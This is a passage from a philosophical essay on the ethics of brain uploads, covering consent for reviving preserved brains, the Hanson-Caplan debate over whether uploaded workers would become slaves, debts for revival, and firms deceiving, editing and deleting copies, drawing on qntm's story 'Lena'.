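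In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) recommend that companies get consent from both the "data donor", the person whose data is used to build an imitation, and the people who will interact with it. In one of their invented cases, a dying parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to an imitation of themselves, and the adult children cannot suspend it without breaching the contract. The researchers also propose dignified ways to retire imitations, clear notices that users are talking to an AI, and a ban on use by children.

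They doubt that a ban on imitations of people who never consented would be workable. Instead, companies could ask relatives whether they had ever talked with the dead person about how he or she wanted to be remembered. That question may make someone think twice about creating an imitation, but it would be far too weak a safeguard for starting a conscious upload.

Organ donation, which supporters of presumed consent could cite, is an imperfect precedent for using uploaded minds. In England, for instance, the law treats most adults as willing donors unless they have opted out. But an uploaded engineer, unlike a transplanted kidney, could suffer, and a firm that wants a cheap engineer has no need comparable to that of a patient whose life a transplant could save.

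Emergency medicine is a better comparison for people who chose preservation but left no instructions about uploading. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking because most people want to live. If uploading is survival, starting an upload might be a similar rescue. But the patient owes the hospital no labour when she wakes up, and presuming that someone wants to live would not entitle a holder to put the upload to work without asking it first.

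## Would uploaded workers be slaves?

Suppose Daniel, a factory engineer, pays to have his brain preserved because he hopes to live again. Sixty years after his death, a manufacturer acquires the brain, scans it and starts an upload. It offers the upload a job running a production line, at a wage that covers little more than the cost of the computer the upload runs on. The upload may resign, but then nobody will pay for the computer. The economist Robin Hanson expects wages roughly this low to be normal in an economy of uploads. In 2016 he and the economist Bryan Caplan debated whether such workers would be slaves.

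### Why wages would fall

A firm that wants another engineer today has to find someone who has spent twenty years growing up and several more training, but if it held an upload of a good engineer, it could make a copy as soon as it had a spare computer.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more of her, so she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. She keeps agreeing to further copies for the same reason, until pay has fallen to the lowest income she would accept. Even if most other lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, their pay would not be protected, because copies of one willing lawyer could take nearly all the work.

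In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that competition would push the wage for each job down to the sum of three costs:

wage = *h* + *T*/*n* + *e*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an upload for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *e* is the extra amount needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the work.

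Suppose living factory engineers earn £50,000 a year. Running an upload at human speed costs £4,000 a year, and the extra payment is £1,000. Training one upload costs £400,000, which its backers want to recover over ten years at £40,000 a year.

| Trained copies | Hardware | Share of training | Extra | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,000 | £40,000 | £1,000 | £45,000 |
| 10 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £1,000 | £9,000 |
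| 100 | £4,000 | £400 | £1,000 | £5,400 |
| 1,000 | £4,000 | £40 | £1,000 | £5,040 |

A living engineer could not survive on £5,040, but an upload could, because it needs only electricity and a computer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the hardware cost by the time 1,000 people had been scanned. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Skilled workers would earn little more than unskilled ones. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says firms would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

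The same passage assumes that enough uploads would be willing to copy themselves and that they would not organise to avoid competing. But a clan that included most of the good engineers might well limit its own numbers to avoid competition. A state could also set a minimum wage, though Hanson expects employers to evade it with hidden copies or lose business to places without one.

His model also assumes that human minds will remain worth copying. He told io9 that, at the pace researchers had reported to him, AI would take two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. AI has advanced much faster than that. If ordinary software could do Daniel's job for less than £4,000 a year, nobody would employ his upload unless they wanted Daniel in particular.

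Caplan accepts that wages would fall. He thinks Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth pushes wages down to subsistence has failed for centuries but would "finally" prove true once people could copy minds. He and Hanson disagree about who would own the workers.

### What would make an upload a slave

In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his own blog, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. A slave is someone for whom another person owns all three. Owners have used these rights in different ways, and Hanson describes four arrangements:

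- *Full control.* The slave has little say over anything, and the owner threatens pain to force particular tasks, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton.
- *Mixed control.* The slave decides many details of the work, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income, which may eventually buy freedom. Owners used this more for domestic slaves and complex jobs.
- *Debt.* The worker has to pay off a loan but mostly chooses where to live and what job to do. The owner keeps the option of inflicting pain for rare situations.
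- *Ransom.* The owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often in return for a debt.

Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery. He finds the other arrangements much closer to what people choose freely, and not strongly objectionable when people do choose them. But a domestic slave with a kind owner is still a slave by Hanson's own definition. The slave has not chosen the arrangement, and the owner can go back to threats at any time.

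The holder of an upload could exercise all three rights without physical violence. The holder could cause pain by changing the simulated body, prevent escape by disconnecting the network, and take the wages before the upload received them.

### Would slavery pay?

Caplan opened the dispute in June 2016 on Econlib by asking why the owners of uploads would not use pain to make them work. After Hanson published his four arrangements, Caplan set out five steps to the conclusion that "a large majority" of uploads would in effect be slaves, with little human personality:

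1. Most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not either.
2. Living people would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know exactly what each worker can do. This is especially true if the employers can select docile people.
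4. Copying would give employers that knowledge. They could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy on pain of torture.
5. Owners would have no reason to relax their control later. Treating uploads well would cost more as their numbers grew, and docile workers would be unlikely to rebel.

Selecting people for docility raises the separate problem of workers who do not mind their treatment. Caplan's argument about threats applies even to workers who do mind it.

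Hanson mainly objects that threats produce bad work in complicated jobs. An overseer can weigh the cotton a slave has picked, but he can't easily tell whether an engineer has thought hard about a fault. In *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson compares uploads to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who work well without anyone threatening to hurt them.

Caplan replied in *The Age of Em* on Bet On It that research on motivation mostly concerns workers who are free to quit, so threats fail because the workers leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave, worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on studies of free workers. But a single success does not show how much the fear contributed, since the scientists may also have wanted to defend their country or enjoyed solving the problem.

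Hanson has a better reply in the history of slavery. Domestic slaves and skilled craftsmen could not quit either, yet their owners often gave them some discretion and income. Caplan thinks owners gave these to craftsmen because they did not know how much each craftsman could produce. An owner who demanded the output of the best tenth of his slaves and executed everyone who fell short would kill 90 per cent of them. In Caplan's view, an owner who had tested copies of the same mind could set the highest quota it could meet, and would not need rewards.

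Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, pointed out that such a test would be informative only if the tasks stayed much the same for a long time. Caplan's argument is therefore more convincing for someone who inspects the same component for decades than for Daniel, who would face a different fault every day. McCluskey added that an owner who checked on fast uploads once a day might be checking only once every three or four years of their subjective time. The owner could appoint other fast uploads as overseers, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers.

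Low wages would also make slavery less profitable. When 1,000 trained copies are competing, a free engineer costs £5,040 and an enslaved one £4,040, so the owner saves only £1,000. The owner would lose that saving if guarding the slave cost more than £1,000 a year or if fear reduced its output by more than about a fifth. Hanson observes that, historically, high wages attracted slavers.

But wages would not be low at first. The first uploaded engineers would compete with living ones who earned £50,000 a year. Someone who owned an upload of an experienced engineer could pay £4,000 of that for the hardware and keep £46,000. Slavery would be most tempting in these early years, when courts had probably not yet decided what an upload was.

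Hanson also draws reassurance from history, but he gets some of the history wrong. He writes that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population in the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen replies in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the share was at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson lists better credit markets among the things that discourage slavery today, but Bradley Hansen notes that well-developed credit markets helped Southerners buy slaves. So a commercial economy can keep most of a state's people enslaved if its laws permit it.

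Caplan's first step, about sympathy and the law, is therefore the most important. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat uploads worse than other mammals and more like characters in a video game. His evidence is episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that someone is a machine. A reader objected that television scripts are very weak evidence, and that these "machines" could beg for their lives and contact their local representatives. Neither of them can know how people would react, but even if people felt little sympathy for uploads, that would be no reason to think the law must reflect their attitude.

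### When the first uploads are already dead

Besides his economic argument, Hanson makes one based on who would be scanned first. He assumes that the first uploads would come from well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Scanning would destroy the brain, so he argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that these people would agree to it only if they expected decent treatment rather than slavery. Scanning them against their will would be murder.

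Daniel is already dead, so the manufacturer does not have to persuade him or kill him. Similarly, Hanson wrote in a 1994 footnote that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them. He suggested that such people might want to give explicit permission to become uploads.

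A living volunteer could bargain before the scan. She could choose between firms, hire a lawyer, and save money to rent a computer if she lost her job. Daniel's money went to his heirs sixty years ago. If he left some in a trust, the trustees would have to decide whether the upload was the person it was meant for. A court that considered Daniel dead and the upload software might not let either of them sue. The upload also could not leave, because the manufacturer would own the computer it was running on.

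Hanson warned that if thieves stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might be "tortured into working as slaves". He imagined cautious uploads living in physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in. The dead could not guard their files this way, because a preserved brain depends entirely on whoever is storing it.

Daniel would have some protection if the law against slavery covered all uploads, however they were made. His skills would be sixty years out of date, so the manufacturer might prefer a recent volunteer, but it needs only one useful person. Hanson points out that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave "could fill a whole slave sector". An employer could search the preserved dead for one suitable engineer, whose copies would then compete with the volunteers who had insisted on better terms. Hanson's assumption about volunteers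 therefore gives the dead almost no protection, and their safety depends almost entirely on his other assumption, that the law forbids slavery.

### Free, but unable to stop

A correct forecast does not make the outcome acceptable. Caplan welcomes the slavery he predicts, but only because he thinks uploads would feel nothing. Someone who accepted his five steps and believed uploads were conscious would have a strong reason to prevent that future. Hanson says he first describes what is likely if nobody intervenes, so that people can decide what to change. But he also writes that near-subsistence pay has been normal for almost every human in history. As Caplan replies, parents would not feel better about a child's poverty on hearing that most people and animals had lived the same way.

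In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson considers several legal positions for cheap machine minds. They might be illegal, the legal slaves of their owners, or free but subject to "eviction" from rented bodies, or to "repossession" if they did not pay their debts. He says his economic conclusions depend little on which of these is most common. The choice matters a great deal morally, though the difference between a slave and a free worker who can be evicted may be smaller than it sounds.

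Suppose the law makes Daniel's upload free. Nobody may hurt it, it can resign, and it owns its £5,040. After paying for hardware and training, it has £1,000 a year left. It is not a slave under the three-part definition, but the manufacturer might still be exploiting it, that is, taking unfair advantage of its position.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed judging whether a price is fair by comparing it with the one a competitive market would produce. By that test, the manufacturer treats the upload fairly, because it pays what any competitor would pay. If it paid much more, it might go out of business. But the test is less convincing when employers can copy workers, because the market wage then mainly reflects one person's willingness to live on very little.

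Hanson expects the money saved on wages to enrich people who own land or businesses that build and supply the machines. The upload's best complaint may therefore be against the rules that give owners all the gains, not against a factory manager with little money to spare. In 1994 Hanson suggested taxing uploads and giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. A tax on the owners could instead pay to keep uploads running when they are out of work.

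The manufacturer also has an advantage that most employers of living people lack, because the upload has to keep earning to keep running. Caplan says that workers' "credible threat to quit" has a huge effect on how much they receive. Daniel's upload could hardly make that threat if the manufacturer knew it would stop running a week after quitting.

Poor people also have to work to live, as the manufacturer could point out, but their employers do not usually control their food and air as well. If the manufacturer owns both the factory and the computer that runs the upload, a dispute about overtime can put the upload's existence at risk. Hanson says that the harder it is for people under mixed control to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves. By that standard, a legally free upload that could not move its files to another company's computer would be very close to being a slave.

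It also matters whether an upload that stops working is deleted or saved. Hanson expects storage to be cheap enough for uploads to archive themselves every five minutes of subjective time. He also expects the cost of running an upload to fall in proportion to its speed, so poor uploads could remain free by running more slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, Daniel's upload would cost £4 a year. The £1,000 it saves in one year would keep it running for 250 years, although it would experience only three months.

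An employer would rarely have to choose between supporting an idle upload at full speed and deleting it, because it could usually save the upload cheaply, although this would be an unusual form of retirement. If it instead deleted uploads that resigned, its other workers would reasonably conclude that they were working under threat of death.

### The debt for being revived

The manufacturer might say that Daniel's upload owes it labour in return for its life. Larry Niven's short story "Rammer", first published in *Galaxy Magazine* in 1971, describes a similar situation. Jerome Corbell wakes up in someone else's body, 200 years after being frozen. The State has chosen him to train as a rammer, a starship pilot. According to Fantastic Fiction's *Rammer*, if he fails, the State will kill him and give the body to another person. According to BookBrainz's *Rammer*, a slightly revised version of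 the story became the first chapter of Niven's novel *A World Out of Time* (1976).

Corbell is not an upload, but the State could defend its treatment of him in the same way as Daniel's manufacturer:

1. Revival is an enormous benefit, and somebody else paid for it.
2. A person who receives an enormous benefit owes something in return.
3. A revived person has nothing to give except labour.
4. So a revived person owes labour to whoever paid for the revival.

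Even if all four claims are true, they do not establish how much labour Corbell owes, what kind, or whether the State may kill him if he fails to provide it. The second claim is also doubtful, because people do not normally owe payment for something they never ordered. If a man cleans his neighbour's windows while she is away and then hands her a bill, she may thank him and refuse to pay. Daniel ordered preservation and hoped to be revived, so he could not complain that revival was unwelcome, but he never agreed to work for the manufacturer in exchange.

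If the upload is a new person, the manufacturer's position is more like a parent's. In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979), the philosopher Jane English argued that grown children owe their parents nothing as repayment, and that what they should do for their parents depends on the love and friendship between them. The manufacturer started the upload to fill a vacancy, so it has even less claim to repayment than a loving parent does.

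Hanson, too, compares an upload deciding whether to copy itself to a parent deciding whether to have a child. In his scenario, the upload usually makes this choice itself. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, reports Hanson's view that such copies would be less likely to resent their existence because an earlier version of themselves had chosen it. Oesterheld adds that in some unregulated futures, uploads might be unable to veto being copied. Nobody gave Daniel's upload a choice, so it cannot be held to a decision of its own.

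The manufacturer could instead argue that even a hard life in the factory is better than staying dead. Hanson reasons similarly when he explains that people sometimes sold themselves or their children into slavery in hard times because it was "better to be fed than dead". If the upload enjoys some of its days and does not want to stop, it may well be better off than if the manufacturer had left the brain in storage.

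A manufacturer cannot justify making an upload work in its factory by saying that the upload would not otherwise exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar case in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A couple who did not plan to have children accept a slaveholder's money to produce a child for him. The child would not otherwise have existed, and may have a life worth living, but the couple and the slaveholder still act wrongly. Once the child exists, the alternative to slavery is freedom. Likewise, the manufacturer could have left the brain alone, but once it has started the upload, it has to compare factory work with the other ways it could treat the upload now.

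If the law required good treatment, some firms would no longer find revival profitable, and some of the dead who would have accepted a hard life would stay dead. That would be a serious loss if uploading is survival. It is a reason to look for other ways to pay for revival, such as insurance or public money, before relying on employers who would revive people only on condition that they could not leave.

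If the upload is Daniel himself, the manufacturer has done something closer to rescuing him, and rescuers can sometimes fairly ask for payment. In the English case of the *Port Caledonia* (1903), the master of a tug found a ship in danger and demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded £200. The tug's master deserved payment for the work, but not whatever he could extract from someone with no alternative. A rescuer also may not throw a swimmer back into the sea for failing to pay, which is roughly what the State threatens to do to Corbell.

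Even a debt limited to real costs could trap an upload on subsistence pay. Suppose it cost £200,000 to scan Daniel's brain and start the first upload. With £1,000 a year to spare, the upload would need 200 subjective years to repay this without interest. At only 1 per cent interest, it would owe another £2,000 each year and could never repay the debt. Hanson thinks employers could usually get enough of what they want through debt, without full control over uploads, but he reports that about 0.3 per cent of the world's population is in slavery today, mostly through debt bondage.

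Copying could make the debt much smaller. If 1,000 copies shared the £200,000 cost of the scan, each would owe £200 and could pay it off in about ten weeks of subjective time. If the manufacturer charged every copy the full amount, it would be demanding £200 million. It could reasonably ask each copy for £200, provided the copy was free to earn the money elsewhere.

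## Is it wrong to use a mind as a tool if it does not object?

Daniel's manufacturer at least offered his upload a job, but a holder could also put an upload to work without asking. Suppose Irene, a tax accountant, dies in hospital, and a firm acquires her preserved brain and scans it. The upload wakes up remembering the ward. The firm tells it that the treatment worked, gives it a simulated fortnight by the sea, and saves its state on a Monday morning when it feels rested. Every working day, the firm starts 200 copies of that state. It tells each one that this is an ordinary Monday, gives it a pile of tax returns, and deletes it at five o'clock. Irene always liked her work, and no copy has ever complained.

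If each copy runs for eight subjective hours, the firm's copies live through 400,000 hours, or about 46 years, in a year of 250 working days. No single copy experiences more than eight hours beyond the saved state.

### What makes a mind a tool

An employer has to ask a worker to do something, and the worker's answer matters. People don't ask a tool anything. They start it when they need it, reset it when it goes wrong and discard it when they have finished. JURIST (2021), a legal news site, discusses a fictional company whose uploads have no legal personhood and could have to do endless intellectual work under threat of permanent deletion. That would be cruel, but a company that threatens an upload still needs it to decide to work. Irene's firm doesn't need its copies to decide, because they don't know there is anything to decide.

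In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. "Merely" matters because everybody uses other people. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver chose the job, knows what the passenger wants and can refuse to carry someone who is violent. Kant's example of merely using a person is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. The lender cannot agree to his plan, because it works only if she does not know about it.

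By that standard, the firm uses Irene's copies merely as means, even though they enjoy the tax returns. They agreed to an ordinary working day, after which they expect to go home. The firm hides from them that they will exist for only eight hours, so they can't agree to that.

Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for Kant's rule in *On What Matters* (2011). He imagined a gangster who regards a coffee seller as no more than a vending machine and would rob him if it were worth the trouble. But the gangster pays for his coffee, and although his attitude is ugly, he does the seller no wrong by buying it. So showing that the firm thinks of its copies as equipment doesn't establish that it wrongs them. The case against the firm is that it lies to them and ends them without asking, which would be wrong even if the managers were fond of them.

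The lack of complaints is also poor evidence that the copies accept their treatment. A complaint would come to light only if a copy knew what the firm was doing and someone listened to it. Even if a copy worked out the truth and begged to be kept running, the firm could delete it at the end of the day, and the next morning's copies would know nothing about it.

### The man in "Lena"

qntm, the pen name of the writer Sam Hughes, published the short story "Lena" in 2021. He wrote it in the style of an encyclopedia article about a computer file. In 2031 a neurology graduate, Miguel Acevedo Álvarez, agrees to a scan that leaves him alive and produces the first human brain image that anyone can run. At first he controls who may copy it. Then other people share it without his permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to control how they use it. He comes to think that uploading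 was the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. By the time of the article he is dead, and his copies have lived through well over a hundred billion subjective years between them.

The story can be read as an argument that consenting once offers little protection when other people can copy a mind. Acevedo agreed to the scan, and his copies are usually willing to help, but their users still wrong them in several ways.

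The first is deception. Mercator (2023) explains in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* that users in the story tell the copies that the year is 2033 and that Acevedo is still alive, partly to protect the copies' mental health and partly to make them cooperate. The lie is hard to defend as a kindness, because the users created the situation that makes the truth so upsetting, and they lie to get more work done. Doctors who hold back bad news from a frightened patient for a few hours do it for the patient's sake.

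Users also choose uploads that are likely to comply. Most uploads in the story wake up disoriented and soon panic, but uploads of Acevedo wake up cheerful and curious. They are popular because users can skip the procedures that force other uploads to cooperate. But Acevedo was cheerful because researchers scanned him before anyone understood what people would do with uploads. The users are taking advantage of his trust in the people who scanned him.

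On menial work, even his copies' performance falls after a few hundred subjective hours, and they openly revolt within another hundred. Users can then start a new copy from the original file. It is as willing as the last one was at first because it has no memory of what made that one rebel. But resetting also makes the copies less useful over time. Mercator points out that their performance declines in the 2060s because their knowledge stops in 2031, and that by 2075 users have to address them in old-fashioned English or Spanish. A worker who had lived through those decades would have kept up with the language.

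The article describes all this in neutral technical language. It lists the copies' "duty cycle" as 99.4 per cent on suitable work, and presents it as an advantage that other uploads "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours". TophWells, a commenter in stickynotememo's discussion thread *Lena by qntm (2021)*, argued that bland phrases like these can hide the worst tortures. Although the language does not hurt the copies directly, a technician who reads that an image has a short docile period may never ask what happens to someone when that period ends.

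TophWells also noticed that users of other uploads apparently repeat the procedures for securing cooperation every time they start one, when they could run them once and save the result. A real holder would probably save the result, as Irene's firm does. Later copies would then not have to go through the procedures, but each would remember going through them unless the holder also erased the memory.

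These wrongs are separate, so a holder could stop committing one and continue with the others. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this with Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make Emma safe and useful, the company tests its behaviour by letting it believe it has escaped, erases its memory when it chooses wrongly, and uses fear to train it out of unwelcome thoughts. For office work, the company puts Emma in the state of someone who has just had a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, exploitation and destruction. If the company stopped lying to Emma, it would still make Emma work without pay and delete unwanted copies.

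They also show why the excuses for these wrongs contradict each other. If the company defended deleting a copy by saying that its life was so bad that ending it was a mercy, the company could not also claim to have treated the copy well while it was running.

qntm has said that the story is about something else. In an essay of January 2022, *"Lena" Isn't about Uploading*, he writes that he did not mean it as a discussion of whether uploads are human or should have rights. He describes it as the fantasy of a business for which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API", an API being the interface through which one program gives instructions to another. He thinks this appetite already exists, and gives the example of Uber drivers, who take instructions from an algorithm. Some readers had concentrated on the technology. *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022),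 a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes his reply that readers may have an opinion about what a story is about, "but I do too".

The comparison with Uber has limits, because a driver can switch off the app and look for another job, and nobody can erase the driver's memory of a bad week. But it still illustrates how people can know that workers are human and prefer a system that keeps them from having to think about it. The debate about consciousness can obscure this danger.

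The story's title refers to another real case. As participants in the MetaFilter discussion noted, engineers used a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén as a standard test image for image-processing software. She had not consented, and some engineers continued to use it after she asked them to stop. The cases differ in that Acevedo's copies, unlike the photograph, can suffer.

### Minds that enjoy serving

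A holder might tell an upload the truth about what it is, what the work is and when the work will end, and the upload might still be delighted. Philosophers have discussed whether it is wrong to use a willing mind mostly for AI systems that people design from scratch, which, unlike uploads, have no earlier life.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making such minds in *Designing People to Serve* (2011). He imagines a machine that builds people to order and a customer who orders someone who loves doing laundry. He argues first that nobody chooses their own basic desires. Evolution and upbringing gave humans a liking for sugar and company, and humans can still live good lives by acting on those desires. He also argues that the person who loves laundry has lost nothing, because he or she would not have existed without that design and now has a life full of satisfying work.

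Many people find the idea disgusting, but Petersen gives this little weight because people have felt the same disgust about many things that turned out to be harmless. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that sympathy for people in servitude has also helped bring about moral progress, so it would be a mistake to ignore these reactions altogether.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to Petersen's position in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They discuss the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants diners to eat it. They also imagine a conscious probe that would happily fly into the sun for a modest scientific gain. If the probe's life is worth as much as a human's, it is making a terrible mistake about its own value, one that its designers built in. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose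 that designers give an AI with human-like moral status a proper sense of its own worth and enough freedom to discover other values.

This is a convincing objection to the probe, because the probe gives up its life for very little. It applies less clearly to the person who loves laundry. Someone can have plenty of self-respect and still wash clothes all day, as long as he would stop if the work began to ruin his health.

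To make the case against willing servants as strong as possible, Bales assumes that they are happy, act morally and could leave at any time. They are created wanting to serve, and want nothing unrelated to serving. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves, for two reasons.

The first reason is about what the servant wants. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill, in which a wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack a will of her own, even if she is content. A servant that cooks only because somebody else wants to eat would be even more servile, because the wife presumably has a few wishes of her own. Bartek Chomanski thinks the trouble with such cases is obsession, not servility. Bales disagrees, but he accepts that this reason applies mainly to servants that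 want to please people, and much less to one that simply loves doing laundry.

Bales's other reason is about where the desires came from, so it covers both kinds of servant. He objects to a creator choosing someone's desires because they make that person useful. He accepts that a person can be autonomous even though other people or evolution shaped her desires. He also thinks a creator could choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, if the creator did so for the being's own good and left it free to reflect on them.

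Petersen could reply that farmers who have children so that they will help on the farm do not usually destroy their children's autonomy. But farm children have other desires and often leave, while Bales's servants have no desire that could lead them to leave. Bales concludes only that there is a moral reason against creating willing servants, which a sufficiently important purpose might outweigh, and he does not say how people should treat those that already exist.

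### When the servant used to be somebody

Irene liked tax returns before the firm had heard of her, and that liking came from her own life. She also planned to retire at sixty, learn to sail and spend more time with her sister. An accurate upload of her would have the same plans, so it would not be a willing servant in Bales's sense, because he assumes that his servants want only to serve. The firm would have to remove those plans to make it one.

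Bales sets this kind of case aside by assuming that nobody has overwritten a servant's earlier desires. But he discusses a similar one, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann, a graduate student, works hard and Beth does not. A dean hypnotises Beth until her mind is like Ann's in all relevant respects. They now work equally hard and have the same values, but Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not, because the dean implanted Beth's values. The firm does what the dean did if it edits a running upload until the upload no longer misses its sister.

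The firm's best answer would be to edit the file before starting it. No running upload would then lose a plan, and the edited upload would, from its first moment, want only to work, like Petersen's person who loves laundry. Whether this answer helps depends on whether people survive uploading.

If the upload is Irene, the firm has altered her while she was unconscious. A surgeon who removed a patient's love for her sister during an operation could not defend himself by saying she was asleep and felt fine afterwards. Petersen's claim that the servant loses nothing would be false, because Irene existed before the edit and had a lot to lose.

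If the upload is someone new, it has not lost any plans. But Bales's objection to the origin of its desires applies fully, because the firm chose those desires to make it useful. Irene may also have a complaint if the dead can be wronged. She wanted her knowledge and character to belong to a life that included her sister, but the firm has kept only the parts it can sell.

Editing is not always wrong. Some living people take medicine for anxiety so that they can do what they already care about, and an upload might ask a holder to remove a phobia for the same reason. That edit would serve the upload's aims, whereas the firm's edit would remove Irene's aims because they compete with the firm's.

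A holder could avoid editing an upload by choosing someone who was already compliant. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, consider whom to upload first and suggest looking for a person who is passive, averse to conflict and strongly attached to other people. They want to prevent a powerful upload from turning against humanity, not to find cheap labour. They also insist on informed volunteers and look for people who value self-direction. An employer who wanted compliant workers would have reason to select for passivity and ignore self-direction.

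Selection is less serious than editing because it takes nothing away from the person selected. A gentle man was gentle before anyone scanned him, and his upload would have the character he developed for himself. But selection can still be exploitative. A con artist who looks for trusting victims can't defend himself by pointing out that they were trusting already.

A holder can also choose which of a person's moods to copy. A dead person's scan would normally contain the memories and feelings of someone close to death, who would be in no condition to work on tax returns. Irene's firm therefore had to run her upload for a while before it could save her state on a good Monday. Her copies are always rested because the firm starts them from that Monday and stops them before Thursday, when she might have thought about resigning. Someone who saw Irene only on Monday mornings would know much less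 about her attitude to her job than her sister did.

### Would the mind approve of its creation?

Bostrom and Shulman propose a test that could apply to both designed minds and uploads. If an AI can evaluate its own coming into existence, its creators should design and treat it so that it will probably approve of having been created. Because the test covers treatment as well as design, creators cannot pass it by treating the AI well only at the start.

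Acevedo's copies would pass if someone asked them just after they started, when they are excited to take part in an experiment. They would probably fail if someone told them the real date and what had happened to the other copies. A mind's answer is informative only if it knows what its life will be like, so the firm would have to tell Irene's copies what happens at five o'clock before it could claim their approval.

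A holder could still cheat by editing an upload to approve of anything. Bostrom and Shulman make an exception for minds that would probably be miserable, which protects an upload that suffers all day but has been edited to believe its suffering is worthwhile.

The exception would not protect a happy, edited upload of Irene. It would pass both parts of the test, because it would approve of its creation and would not be miserable, even though the firm had cut out everything Irene cared about apart from tax. The test works better for a designed mind, which has no earlier self that could object. The firm could first ask an unedited upload whether it approved of the proposed change. If it was horrified, its edited successor's approval would count for very little.

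This creates a problem if the firm has already made the edit. The edited upload may be happy and may not want its love for its sister back. Forcing the old desires on it would overwrite its mind a second time. The firm could instead tell it what happened, give it Irene's letters and offer to restore what is missing. But a refusal would be hard to interpret if the edit also removed any curiosity about the offer.

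### A death or a forgotten afternoon?

Even a well-informed, unedited upload might want to use short-lived copies. An accountant with too much work could copy itself at noon and take the afternoon off while the copy finished the accounts by five. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls such a copy a "spur" and expects uploads to make them all the time. He thinks they would not usually regard a spur's end as a death, but more as forgetting the afternoon, much as someone who drinks too much at a party may forget it the next day.

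The comparison is strongest when only one upload is running. Suppose an upload works from noon until five, and the holder then restores its noon state and lets it carry on with its life. This is very like complete amnesia for an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a use for this kind of forgetting. A digital inspector could search a private computer for signs of crime and report whether it found any. It would then discard its memory of the search, to protect the owner's privacy, and go on to its next job.

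When a spur finishes the accounts, it stops, while the upload that took the afternoon off carries on. The spur never wakes up again, so its ending differs from a person forgetting an afternoon. If it learns at five o'clock that a very similar upload will go out to dinner in its place, it may find little comfort in that. Hanson can answer that it has lost only five hours that nobody else remembers, since its earlier memories, friends and plans continue in the other upload.

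Bradley and Saad hold that completely deleting a copy, such as one of Emma's, destroys a distinct person and normally wrongs that person seriously. On one standard theory, death is bad because it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad observe that an emulation that could live indefinitely might have much more to lose than a human who dies.

On Hanson's view, the loss depends on the copy's unique memories, so a copy loses much less if the holder deletes it after five hours than after ten years. On theirs, the loss depends on the copy's future, and it might have just as much life ahead of it in both cases. Either view is hard to believe if nothing else counts, since the first implies that a newly started copy's terror of being deleted hardly matters, and the second that the two deletions are equally bad.

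Both measures seem to count, so the end of a willing spur is a smaller loss than an ordinary death but a larger one than forgetting a party. A holder could reduce this loss further by saving the copy's final state, which would at least keep open the possibility of running it again.

The forgotten-afternoon view does not excuse Irene's firm. A guest who forgets a party still goes home, meets friends and grows older. The firm deletes all 200 copies and starts the next day's from the same Monday. No upload of Irene ever has an evening, so no one is left who has forgotten the afternoon. The file preserves her memories, but the firm uses it only to start the same Monday again, which does not give her a life in which to use them.

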